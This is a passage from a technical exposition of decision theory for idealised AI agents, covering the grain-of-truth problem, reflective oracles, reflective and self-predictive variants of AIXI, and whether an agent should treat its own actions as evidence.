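They might still predict each other well by luck. If the second robot happens to cooperate every time, the short program "always cooperate" predicts it perfectly. For any fixed number of steps, there is also a program that lists the second robot's moves. But each binary move on the list makes the program about one bit longer and halves its weight, so such lists predict no better than a coin toss.

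### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty before anyone raised it for AIXI. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game each give some probability to the policies the others actually follow, play comes close to a *Nash equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing policy alone. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policies for players who believe the others' policies come from that class.

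Small classes with this property exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a set step or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no set step and cooperates as long as the other player does. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these policies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect for good, which is also a policy in the class.

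The property is lost if one adds TitForTat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player might still defect first because it expects the other to defect soon. But the other might now be playing TitForTat, which would return to cooperation after the player does. With the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0 from the twin prisoner's dilemma, trying once or twice to restore cooperation loses one point per try, while success raises the payoff from 1 to 3 points per step. If many steps remain, even a small chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. The best policy may therefore defect first and later return to cooperation. This policy is not in the enlarged class, because the original policies never return to cooperation and TitForTat never defects first.

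Adding the missing policy to the class changes what the players believe, because each must now allow for opponents who use it. The best reply to the new mixture may then be yet another policy outside the class. The class of all computable policies has the same problem. The best policy for a player with a Solomonoff-style prior over that class is incomputable, and expanding the class to include it would require players to predict incomputable opponents.

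Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* why two easy solutions are not useful. One is to take a single Nash equilibrium and let each player be certain of the others' policies in it, but then no player learns anything. The other is to take all possible policies, but there are uncountably many, so no prior can give each of them a positive probability.

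### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

The first step towards a better solution was a new kind of oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted a foundation for game theory in which other players are an ordinary part of the environment. They use machines that can toss coins and consult an oracle. A query to the oracle names a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. It asks whether $T$, when run on $x$ with this same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. A *reflective oracle* answers by the following rules:

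1. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the answer is 1.
2. If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the answer is 0.
3. In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

If $T$ always produces an output, the third rule applies only when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$. If $T$ may run forever, the rule can apply to a range of thresholds. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but may give either answer in between. In the stricter version that Fallenstein and colleagues define, the oracle has a single cutoff in this range, say 0.4, and answers as if $T$ always stopped and output 1 with probability 0.4.

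The random answers prevent the contradiction that ruled out earlier oracles. For example, a machine can query the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. A standard theorem of computability theory lets a program refer to its own code in this way. Let $y$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-y$. If $y$ is below one half, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, and the first rule requires $y = 1$. If $y$ is above one half, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time, and the second rule requires $y = 0$. Only $y = 1/2$ is consistent, so the oracle answers 1 half the time and the machine outputs 1 half the time.

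The oracle's output is a fair coin flip because the threshold is one half. If the machine instead queries the oracle with a threshold of one third and outputs the opposite of the result, the oracle has to return 1 two thirds of the time, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one third.

The remaining step is to show that one oracle can answer all queries consistently, including those about machines that query each other. The proof treats an oracle as an infinite table that gives, for each query, the probability of the answer 1. A second table lists the output probabilities of all machines. Each pair of tables determines a set of permitted revisions. The revised answer must be 1 if the machine's listed probability is above the query's threshold and 0 if it is below, while if the two are equal, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability. The proof revises the output probabilities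 by following each machine for one step of its computation, averaging over coin tosses and the oracle's answers.

A reflective oracle is a pair of tables that belongs to its own set of permitted revisions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if the sets of revisions are never empty, have no gaps, and do not change abruptly in a certain technical sense. The sets meet these conditions because of the freedom at equality. For the contrary machine with threshold one half, the revised $y$ is 1 when the old $y$ is below one half and 0 when it is above. Without the freedom at exactly one half, the revised $y$ would jump from 1 to 0 and never equal the old $y$. Fallenstein and colleagues note that the proof closely resembles the proof that every game with finitely many actions has a Nash equilibrium.

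### Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

With a reflective oracle, a predictor can be one of its own hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues use as hypotheses all machines with access to the oracle that read the symbols so far and output the next one. Some of these machines run forever on some inputs, so they replace each such machine with one that always stops. The replacement queries the oracle on whether the original outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. On tails, it moves the threshold to 0.75 after a yes or 0.25 after a no, and repeats the process, halving the size of the move each time. If the original outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the successive answers are 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.7. The replacement outputs the first digit with probability one half, the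 second with probability one quarter, and so on, so it also outputs 1 with probability 0.7.

The predictor draws one of these replacement machines at random according to the prior. It computes the probability that the machine would have produced the data so far, keeps the machine with that probability, and otherwise draws again. Once it keeps a machine, it outputs that machine's next symbol. This procedure does Bayesian updating by random sampling. In the earlier example, a program that always prints 1 started with four times the weight of one that tosses fair coins. After the data 111, the predictor keeps the first program every time it draws it and the coin-tossing one an eighth of the time, which gives the same odds of 32 to 1.

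The procedure uses only coin tosses and oracle queries, so it belongs to the class of machines it uses as hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues show that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every environment that such a machine can compute. One of these environments outputs whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability. There the predictor settles on a probability of one half, which is correct because the environment's output is then a fair coin toss.

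Reflective AIXI adds a planner. A pair of actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$, both between 0 and 1, defines a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.6 and $\beta$ is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55 and the oracle answers 1, so the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which is harmless because both actions are optimal. The ties that kept ordinary AIXI from being limit computable are therefore no longer an obstacle. Leike and colleagues proved that this method gives an optimal policy for every environment in the class, and that the class contains the Bayesian mixture over itself. The mixture therefore gives positive weight to an environment that contains a second reflective AIXI.

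This also affects V_V's handover hypotheses, which critics expected to be long because no program can match AIXI exactly. With a reflective oracle, the subroutine that takes over the robot can be an exact copy of the agent, and a fixed number of bits can describe it however long the robot's record grows. Such hypotheses could start with more weight, which would give the agent more reason to buy the shield against cosmic rays.

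### An oracle that ordinary computers can approach

The first existence proof included no method for finding a reflective oracle, and it was unclear whether one could be approximated. Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable. Their algorithm lists all queries in order, and at stage $k$ it looks for answers to the first $k$, with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs each machine in those queries for $k$ steps and checks that the answers do not violate the rules. Then it refines the answers and adds another query. If no refinement passes the check, it goes back a stage and tries different answers there. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm revises each stage only finitely often, and the answers converge.

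It follows that reflective oracles are weaker than halting oracles. If a method could decide from every reflective oracle whether a program halts, one could combine it with the algorithm above to build a machine that works out what the oracle predicts about it and reliably does the opposite, which is impossible. Even so, no program computes a reflective oracle outright. The algorithm's answers eventually reach any desired accuracy, but it never indicates when they have.

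### Matching pennies between equals

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a point if the sides match, and the second wins a point if they differ. A player who expects heads even slightly more often than tails has a single best move, and an opponent who predicts that move can beat it. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, both players choose at random with equal odds. The game is a hard test for Bayesian learners because a Bayesian player always has a best policy that is deterministic.

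Wyeth and colleagues proved that reflective players who know the rules of a repeated game, but not each other's policies, approach a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care almost only about the current round, they end up choosing heads about half the time. Each player's prior is a mixture over all policies that a machine with the reflective oracle can compute. The main step in the proof is showing that this mixture is itself computable with the oracle, even when a program can only approximate the prior weights from below. The best reply to the mixture is then also one of these policies, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Leike and colleagues suggested this result in 2016 without a full proof, and wrongly required each player to know that the others were Bayesian.

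Several theorems had seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar had shown that, in many games, no class of policies can have all four of these properties: the players learn to predict each other; simple changes to a policy, such as renaming the actions, keep it in the class; a nearly best reply is always available; and every random policy has a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the random policy gives some minimum probability. The reflective class lacks the fourth property. It contains a policy that at step $t$ asks the oracle what the $t$-th machine on a list of all machines would do, and then does the opposite. No deterministic policy in the class can be its counterpart, because each one is somewhere on that list, and the one in place 500, for example, would take an action at step 500 that this policy is certain not to take.

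Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another difficulty in 2001. If the payoffs in matching pennies change by tiny random amounts, the two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players will then not randomise, so they will either exploit each other or fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and does not cover changes by arbitrary real numbers. Also, the oracle decides how to treat machines that never stop, and this influences the players' expectations enough to make the two values exactly equal. The answer is sound, but the result depends heavily on exact ties, which an ordinary computer that estimates values to finite accuracy could not detect.

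Players who do not know the rules may also never reach an equilibrium, even when their priors contain a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by adapting, but each has a prior that gives high probability to receiving nothing ever again if it departs from its routine. Neither player experiments, so they never find out that this is false.

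Leike and colleagues therefore turn to *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for some time, and then draws again. This makes it try things that a cautious Bayesian would avoid. If all agents do this, the probability that each one's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply approaches 1. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment, even if the agents do not initially know that the others exist. The policies are also limit computable. But in his thesis Leike warns that two such agents may not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is an equilibrium too. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance.

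### What the oracle leaves out

A reflective AIXI can know that the second robot runs the same program as it does and still not treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. In the games Leike and colleagues define, the players' simultaneous moves are statistically independent given the history, and each environment still takes the agent's action as an input. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano likewise state that their agents follow causal decision theory.

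The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what this means in practice. Divide the payoffs by 4 so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth $3c/4$ and defecting is worth $(3c+1)/4$. The machine that compares the two outputs 1, for "cooperate", with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3c}{4} - \frac{3c+1}{4} + 1\right) = \frac{3}{8}$$

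This is below one half for every $c$, so the oracle always answers 0 and the agent defects. Its twin does the same. Both correctly predict that $c$ is 0, but neither expects that its own cooperation would have coincided with the other's. Later designs such as Self-AIXI and the reflective universal inductor use the same kind of oracle but also predict the agent's own actions.

All the agents in these theorems must also share one reflective oracle, and many such oracles exist. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own output is 1 with probability above one half, and then outputs the answer. One reflective oracle can return 1 and another 0, and both are consistent. Similarly, two drivers who must choose a side of the road will agree if a shared oracle picks one equilibrium for both. With different oracles, one driver may expect both to keep left while the other expects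 both to keep right. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a common oracle hard to justify for players in general, but more reasonable for an agent predicting itself and perhaps for members of a common culture.

Real machines have no reflective oracle, as Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge. They expect real predictors to need probabilities for mathematical facts, such as what another program will output, when there is no time to work them out. The limit-computable oracle does not provide these probabilities. A robot that must choose a door within a second would have to use whatever answer the algorithm had reached by then, with no bound on the error. The theory also does not cover a robot whose rival has twice its computing power, because it gives every agent the same oracle and assumes that using it takes no computation.

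## Using one's own actions as evidence

A predictor that includes itself among its hypotheses can assign probabilities to its own possible next actions. Once it has acted, it has to decide whether to treat the action as evidence about the rest of the world.

Suppose an agent faces a lamp and two buttons. It presses the left button with probability 0.9 in world A and 0.1 in world B. Whichever button it presses, the lamp then turns green in world A and red in world B. Each world has a prior probability of 0.5. The agent presses left but has not yet looked at the lamp. If it uses a joint model of actions and percepts, it counts the press as evidence. Its probability for world A rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so it expects green with probability 0.9. If it updates on percepts alone, its probability of green stays at 0.5.

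Which agent is right depends on what the figures 0.9 and 0.1 describe. They might describe the agent's own behaviour, for example if world A is a warm room and heat affects the agent's processor in a way that makes it more likely to press left. In 1,000 rounds, half in each world, the agent then presses left 450 times in A and 50 times in B, and the lamp turns green after 450 of these 500 presses, as the joint model predicts. But the figures might come from the records of an earlier operator who had a hint about the colour, while the agent itself chooses a button by tossing a coin. It then presses left 250 times in each world, and the lamp turns green after half of those presses, so the agent that ignored its own action is right.

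### Copying an expert who knew more

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, study the second kind of case. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Someone who builds a joint model from the expert's record can use it to predict the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of one half. After the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

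When an agent that does not know where the prize is uses the same model to act, it picks a box at random, since the model gives both the same probability. If it then treats its choice as evidence, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, and it is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They propose treating the agent's action as an intervention, the "do" of causal decision theory. The agent then still gives each box a probability of one half after choosing, and changes its belief only when it sees what is in the opened box.

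The remedy requires knowing what causes what. If the prize went into whichever box the agent chose, the agent should be certain of finding it. A record of the expert's successes looks the same whether or not the choice determines where the prize is. The two ways of updating also agree if the agent can see where the prize is before it chooses, because its action then adds nothing to what it knows about the boxes.

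### Planning many steps ahead

A planner faces the same problem with actions it is only considering. Everitt, Leike and Hutter's 2015 work extends the causal and evidential rules to agents that act many times. Write $h$ for the history, $a$ for the next action, $\pi$ for the agent's whole plan and $s$ for the hidden state. As in a single choice, the rules differ mainly in the probabilities they give to the hidden states:

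$$\text{causal: } P(s\mid h)\qquad \text{action-evidential: } P(s\mid h,a)\qquad \text{policy-evidential: } P(s\mid h,\pi)$$

The action-evidential agent updates only on its next action. The policy-evidential agent also updates on what it would do later, including in situations that may never arise. The causal rule has only one version, because interventions provide no evidence, whether the plan contains one or many.

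Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents and tested them on longer versions of Newcomb's problem and the kitten problem. In one, the agent can first pay \$300,000 for a contract that fines it \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. In another, it can look into the closed box before choosing. In the third, it can pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite before the agent meets any kitten.

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
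|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a contract | declines, takes one box | declines, takes one box | signs, takes one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | does not look, takes one box | does not look, takes one box | does not care, takes both |
| Kitten with a doctor | sees doctor, does not stroke | skips doctor, does not stroke | sees doctor, strokes |

The causal agent signs the contract if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract then influences the prediction. It gets \$700,000 instead of \$1,000, but the evidential agents get the full \$1,000,000 without paying for the contract. They refuse to look into the box because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. The policy-evidential agent notes at the outset that it would not stroke a kitten, takes this as a sign of good health, and skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by how much utility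 they earn. They accept neither kind of rule as the final answer, because the evidential rules do better in the Newcomb problems and the causal rule does better with the kittens.

Even their causal agent treats its past actions as evidence, because $P(s \mid h)$ depends on how probable each earlier action was under each hidden state. Suppose the lamp stays dark until the second press. When the causal agent considers its first press, it gives world A a probability of 0.5. Once it has pressed left, that press is part of the history, and the probability rises to 0.9. The planning formula takes this change of belief into account. If green is worth more than red, the agent will therefore press left first because doing so raises its expectation of green later, although the press does not affect the lamp. The agent follows the causal rule for the current step but reasons evidentially about later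 steps.

The causal rule also depends on how the designer describes the problem. The designer could leave out the hidden state and say only that the lamp turns green with probability 0.9 after a left press and 0.1 after a right press. All observable events keep the same probabilities, and the evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now expects green with probability 0.9 if it presses left. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. This is a serious gap for an agent that learns from experience, because its record of actions and percepts fits both descriptions equally well.

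### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) gives a universal agent a self-model to reduce the amount of search it needs. Programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level, search through many possible moves and then train a network to predict the move the search will pick. Later searches then need less computation. The paper's agent, Self-AIXI, goes further and replaces almost all of the search with predictions of its own actions.

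Self-AIXI keeps two separate mixtures. One, $\xi$, ranges over environments and predicts percepts. The other, $\zeta$, ranges over policies and predicts the agent's own actions. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of every policy by the probability it gave to the action taken, and the weight of every environment by the probability it gave to the percept. With a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, it takes the action with the highest value $Q$:

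$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\bigl(r+\gamma V(hae)\bigr),\qquad V(h)=\sum_{a}\zeta(a\mid h)\,Q(h,a)$$

AIXI maximizes over its actions at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI maximizes only over its present action and assumes that afterwards it will act as its self-model predicts. The chosen action is at least as good as the self-model's average, so each step tends to improve slightly on the predicted behaviour. The self-model then learns from the improved action, which makes its estimates of later rewards more accurate.

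Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the best value AIXI could achieve from the same history shrinks to zero. The self-model learns to predict the agent, so in the long run no single departure from the predicted behaviour appears to increase value. They then apply a lemma that a policy is close to the best one if no single departure would improve it. In experiments with small approximations of both agents, the self-predicting agent did better in three environments and equally well in two.

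The first of the proof's two assumptions is that the agent's actual policy belongs to the class of policies its self-model ranges over. This is the grain-of-truth condition applied to the agent itself. The 2023 paper gives no interesting class with this property, but Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to define one.

The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", concerns actions the agent does not take. It limits how far the policy can fall short of the best achievable value after each possible next action. The shortfall after the worst action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the average shortfall on the agent's own path, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it can be only about one percent larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues report that nobody has shown this for any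 combination of policy and environment classes.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this assumption nearly amounts to the conclusion, and gives an example in which it fails. An agent on an island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes that it will do the best thing once in the water, so it jumps. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives swimming a probability of 0.5, jumping has an expected value of only 0.5, so it stays. It would have swum, but it gets no direct evidence of this unless it jumps.

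In this case, the agent's choice can depend on whether it treats the action it is considering as evidence about its own policy. Suppose its self-model gives equal weight to two policies: a swimmer, which jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims, and a panicker, which jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks. If the agent leaves the weights alone while it considers jumping, it values the jump at 0.5 and stays. If it updates on the jump, the swimmer's weight rises to 0.9, so it values the jump at 0.9 and jumps. The 2023 paper is inconsistent about whether the agent updates. One of its equations leaves the weights alone, which Wyeth and colleagues think is a mistake because it would make Self-AIXI follow a kind of causal decision theory for one step. They define the agent so that it updates. If both policies are equally likely to jump, however, the update doesn't change the weights, and the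 agent still stays.

In either version, Self-AIXI learns only about itself from its action. Its weights on policies and environments are independent, so pressing the left button gives it no evidence about the lamp, and its probability for the lamp stays at 0.5. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent *decoupled*. Catt and colleagues see a safety benefit in this separation because people could inspect the self-model on its own.

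### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to let actions be evidence about the world is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, actions included. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this agent, which they call joint AIXI, because many people had assumed that it fails but nobody had published a detailed study. Its hypotheses $\nu_i$ give probabilities to complete strings of actions and percepts. With prior weights $w_i$, and $\xi$ now standing for the mixture of all these hypotheses, the agent predicts the next percept by

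$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid h,a),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

The weight of a hypothesis depends on how well it predicted the agent's actions, including the one under consideration. Joint AIXI reasons like the action-evidential agent, and in the lamp example it assigns green a probability of 0.9.

This weakens the guarantees about the agent's learning. Unlike AIXI, the agent has to predict its own actions, but no program in its hypothesis class can compute the maximisation it uses to choose them. The convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction therefore does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions and considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

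In their simple test environment, the action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a copy of the action. AIXI can represent this rule as a short program that always predicts correctly, so it soon learns the rule whatever actions it takes. But there is an infinite sequence of actions on which joint AIXI never settles on the rule. The probability it gives the correct percept keeps dropping below some fixed level under 1, so the product of these probabilities goes to zero. For example, a hundred probabilities of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003. The proof uses a theorem about bit sequences that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published in 2011. The sequence of actions cannot be computable, but a person would still find the percepts trivial to predict.

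*Normalisation* is a partial remedy. Because some programs stop printing, the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

Together, the two results also show what goes wrong without normalisation. In the copying environment, the weight on the wrong percept becomes negligible compared with the weight on the right one. The missing probability belongs to programs that print the history up to the latest action and then print nothing more. If we interpret missing probability as the chance of death, as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* does, the agent learns that any percept it receives will match its action, but it keeps suspecting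 that it is about to die.

Wyeth and Hutter doubted that normalisation would work for environments with random percepts, and left the question open. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) shows that a different predictor, which uses a reflective oracle, learns both deterministic and random patterns at selected positions in a sequence, even if the other positions follow no computable rule. In an agent's history, the selected positions would be the percepts and the others the actions.

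The argument compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis, which predicts percepts using the rule to be learned, such as "copy the action", and predicts actions using the predictor's own probabilities. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class, so the hybrid does too and has positive prior weight. The predictor's total log loss can therefore exceed the hybrid's by at most a fixed amount. Because the two always agree on actions, any excess comes from percepts. If the hybrid has prior weight 2^-100, the predictor gives the true percept a probability of one half or less on at most 100 steps, whatever the actions are. The ordinary universal predictor has no such hybrid in its class, because its own forecasts are too hard to compute.

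These results leave open how the original joint AIXI would behave, because it chooses its own actions and might never produce one of the bad sequences. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments, and they think the difficulty of proving anything about it justifies Hutter's decision to make actions an input. Kusum's bound also covers only the percepts that follow actions actually taken, so an agent can predict these well and still be wrong about what would have followed the actions it passed over.

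### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines the joint model with a reflective oracle in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. Like Self-AIXI, it looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest expected reward, given that it takes this action and then behaves as its model predicts. Like joint AIXI, it has a single distribution over actions and percepts. The oracle makes the agent's policy one of the agent's own hypotheses, so in environments the oracle can handle, the agent's forecasts of both percepts and actions converge along the path it actually takes.

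Self-reflective AIXI can learn about some kinds of damage to itself that AIXI cannot. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in certain rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose a job in such a room is worth 1 if the robot does it properly and 0 otherwise, a job elsewhere is worth 0.5, and the robot misbehaves on 70 percent of its visits to the room. AIXI goes back every time because it assumes that from now on it will act as planned. Self-reflective AIXI learns from its past actions, without needing a theory of radiation, that it behaves properly on only 30 percent of visits. It therefore values the room at 0.3 and works elsewhere.

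Wyeth shows that, with reflective oracles, using a joint distribution over actions and percepts instead of Self-AIXI's separate policy and environment mixtures makes little difference. The joint class contains a hypothesis that combines the two mixtures. Conversely, the policy mixture contains the joint model's forecasts of actions, and the environment mixture contains its forecasts of percepts. Each agent's distribution is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the other's. The agents start with different biases, but enough data can overcome either bias.

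In the warm room, with world A or B drawn afresh each round, Self-AIXI cannot represent the heat as a common cause of its button press and the lamp's colour. But its environment mixture contains a program in which the lamp turns green nine times in ten after a left press and one time in ten after a right press. This program fits the record, so the agent learns the correlation but mistakes it for an effect of the button. This is the same change of description that altered the causal agent's behaviour earlier. The choice between joint and separate beliefs therefore matters most in situations that occur only once or a few times, when the record is too short to correct the prior.

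No one has proved that self-reflective AIXI does as well as AIXI when AIXI's assumptions hold. Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent will act almost optimally if it assigns a high enough probability to continuing to act sensibly, then added a note that the proof is broken. The agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, as in the swimmer example. Agents designed to assume that they will behave well at every later step avoid this problem, but they cannot learn that radiation makes them misbehave. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

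### Actions as interventions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, starts from the same joint hypotheses and draws the opposite conclusion about updating. An agent's own actions are choices, so they should never count as evidence. For a history of actions $a_k$ and observations $o_k$, with $h_{k-1}$ for everything before step $k$, the two rules weight a program $p$ as follows:

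$$\text{joint: } w(p)\prod_k \nu_p(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\,\nu_p(o_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)\qquad\quad \text{intervention: } w(p)\prod_k \nu_p(o_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

The intervention rule leaves out the probability each program assigned to the agent's actions. Suppose two programs make the same predictions about how the world responds, but one predicts a left press with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5. After ten left presses, the joint rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first program by about 357, even though both predicted the world's responses equally well. The intervention rule leaves the odds unchanged.

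The drift can lead to false beliefs if the agent also draws its actions from the model. Suppose the lamp stays dark for a long time and the agent presses left once by chance. Under the joint rule, world A now has a weight of 0.9, which raises the probability of another left press from 0.5 to 0.82. Further presses keep shifting the weights until the agent is almost certain of one world. Its first choices were random and unrelated to the lamp, so half the time it ends up almost certain of the wrong world.

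Wyeth and Hutter mentioned a mixture with essentially this update in an aside. They note that it includes hypotheses that suit both causal and evidential reasoning, but evaluates them all by the causal standard. They also show that it assigns every string of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI assigns it, so it cannot fail on the copying environment. The intervention rule thus restores the guarantee that joint AIXI lost by predicting its own actions.

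Ortega's agent draws each action from its weighted programs instead of maximising reward. It learns what to do from demonstrations, which count as evidence because the world produced them. For example, the agent might face a long series of questions, each with one right answer, where a coin toss decides each time whether the world shows the answer or the agent must give it. If the program behind the world's side of the exchange has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ and the coin is fair, the agent's expected number of mistakes is at most about 69, however long the series runs. The bound is $100 \ln 2$ times the odds that a question goes to the agent.

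The guarantee requires that the agent cannot tell in advance which questions it will have to answer. If a signal came before the agent's turn, two programs could both match every answer observed from the world but prescribe different actions after the signal. The agent's own answers are not evidence, so answering more questions would not show it which program to follow. Ortega also states that the theorem guarantees neither high reward nor safety.

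The intervention rule is hard to fault for the effects of a deliberate choice, but it excludes too much when applied to all of an agent's outputs. In an example adapted from Everitt and colleagues, someone who notices that they have been looking at pictures of cats for an hour may reasonably suspect that the air in the room is bad. A robot might likewise swerve left with probability 0.9 when its processor overheats and 0.1 when it is cool. Three swerves in a row favour overheating by 729 to 1, but the intervention rule does not let the robot use them as evidence. Filming the swerves would not help, because both hypotheses predict the same film once the swerve has happened. A thermometer would help under either rule. If it showed the agent everything that affects its choices, the action would carry no further information about the hidden state, and the two rules would agree.

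### Correlations that stop at one's own choice

An agent that uses the evidential approach risks applying a correlation to its own choice when the correlation doesn't hold for that choice. People with the parasite may stroke kittens more often because they follow their inclinations. But an agent that calculates whether to stroke the kitten, and would reach the same answer with or without the parasite, can't learn from that answer whether it has the parasite. The correlation comes from the choices of others, or from choices the agent made before it began to calculate.

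Experience only partly corrects such a mistake. Suppose a green lamp gives a reward of 1 and a red lamp 0, and pressing the right button adds 0.2 whatever the colour. The agent bases its estimates on the operator who had a hint. It expects 0.9 from the left button and 0.3 from the right, so it always presses left. But the worlds come up equally often, and the agent's choice, unlike the operator's, does not depend on which one it is in. The left button therefore yields 0.5 on average, while the right would yield 0.7.

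The agent soon notices that green is less common than it expected. A record of ten green and ten red lamps is more than 27,000 times as likely under a forecast of 0.5 as under the forecast of 0.9. But the record also fits the hypothesis that the lamp is green half the time after a left press and one time in ten after a right press. If the prior favours that hypothesis, the left button still looks better, by 0.5 to 0.3. The agent keeps pressing it and loses 0.2 per round, even though its forecasts for that button are perfectly accurate.

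## Learning that other minds choose as one does

The operator's record misled the agent because the operator had a hint and the agent did not. But if a second robot runs the agent's own program and faces the same situation, any reasoning that leads the agent to cooperate also leads that robot to cooperate, so the correlation extends to the agent's own choice. The agent still has to find out that the other robot runs the same program, and then decide whether to act on that knowledge.

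Meulemans and colleagues have developed the fullest theory of such an agent. The agent uses a single predictive model of itself and its environment to infer from experience how similar other agents are to it. In much of the earlier work on cooperation between similar programs, the players could read each other's source code or were given a score for how alike they were.

### Hypotheses that contain the agent

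A *universe* here is a hypothesis about the agent and its environment together. It gives a probability to every history of actions and percepts. Given a history $h$, the policy part of a universe $\lambda$, $\lambda(a\mid h)$, describes how the agent acts, and the environment part, $\lambda(e\mid h,a)$, describes how the rest of the world, including any other agents, responds. The agent gives each universe a prior weight $w(\lambda)$ and updates the weights on its actions as well as its percepts. The weighted average of all universes, $\rho$, provides a self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$ and an environment model $\rho(e\mid h,a)$.

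An *embedded best response* is a policy that, after every history, earns the highest expected reward when percepts follow $\rho(e\mid h,a)$. Joint AIXI plans in the same action-evidential way, but its hypothesis class leaves out its own policy. The definition also requires $\rho$ to give every history and every next action a positive probability, since otherwise some conditional probabilities would be undefined. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a *grain of uncertainty*, and including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it.

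The rule is easiest to follow when every universe is deterministic. Suppose an agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0, and considers four universes:

| Universe | Weight | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 3 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | 1 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 0.1 | 4 |

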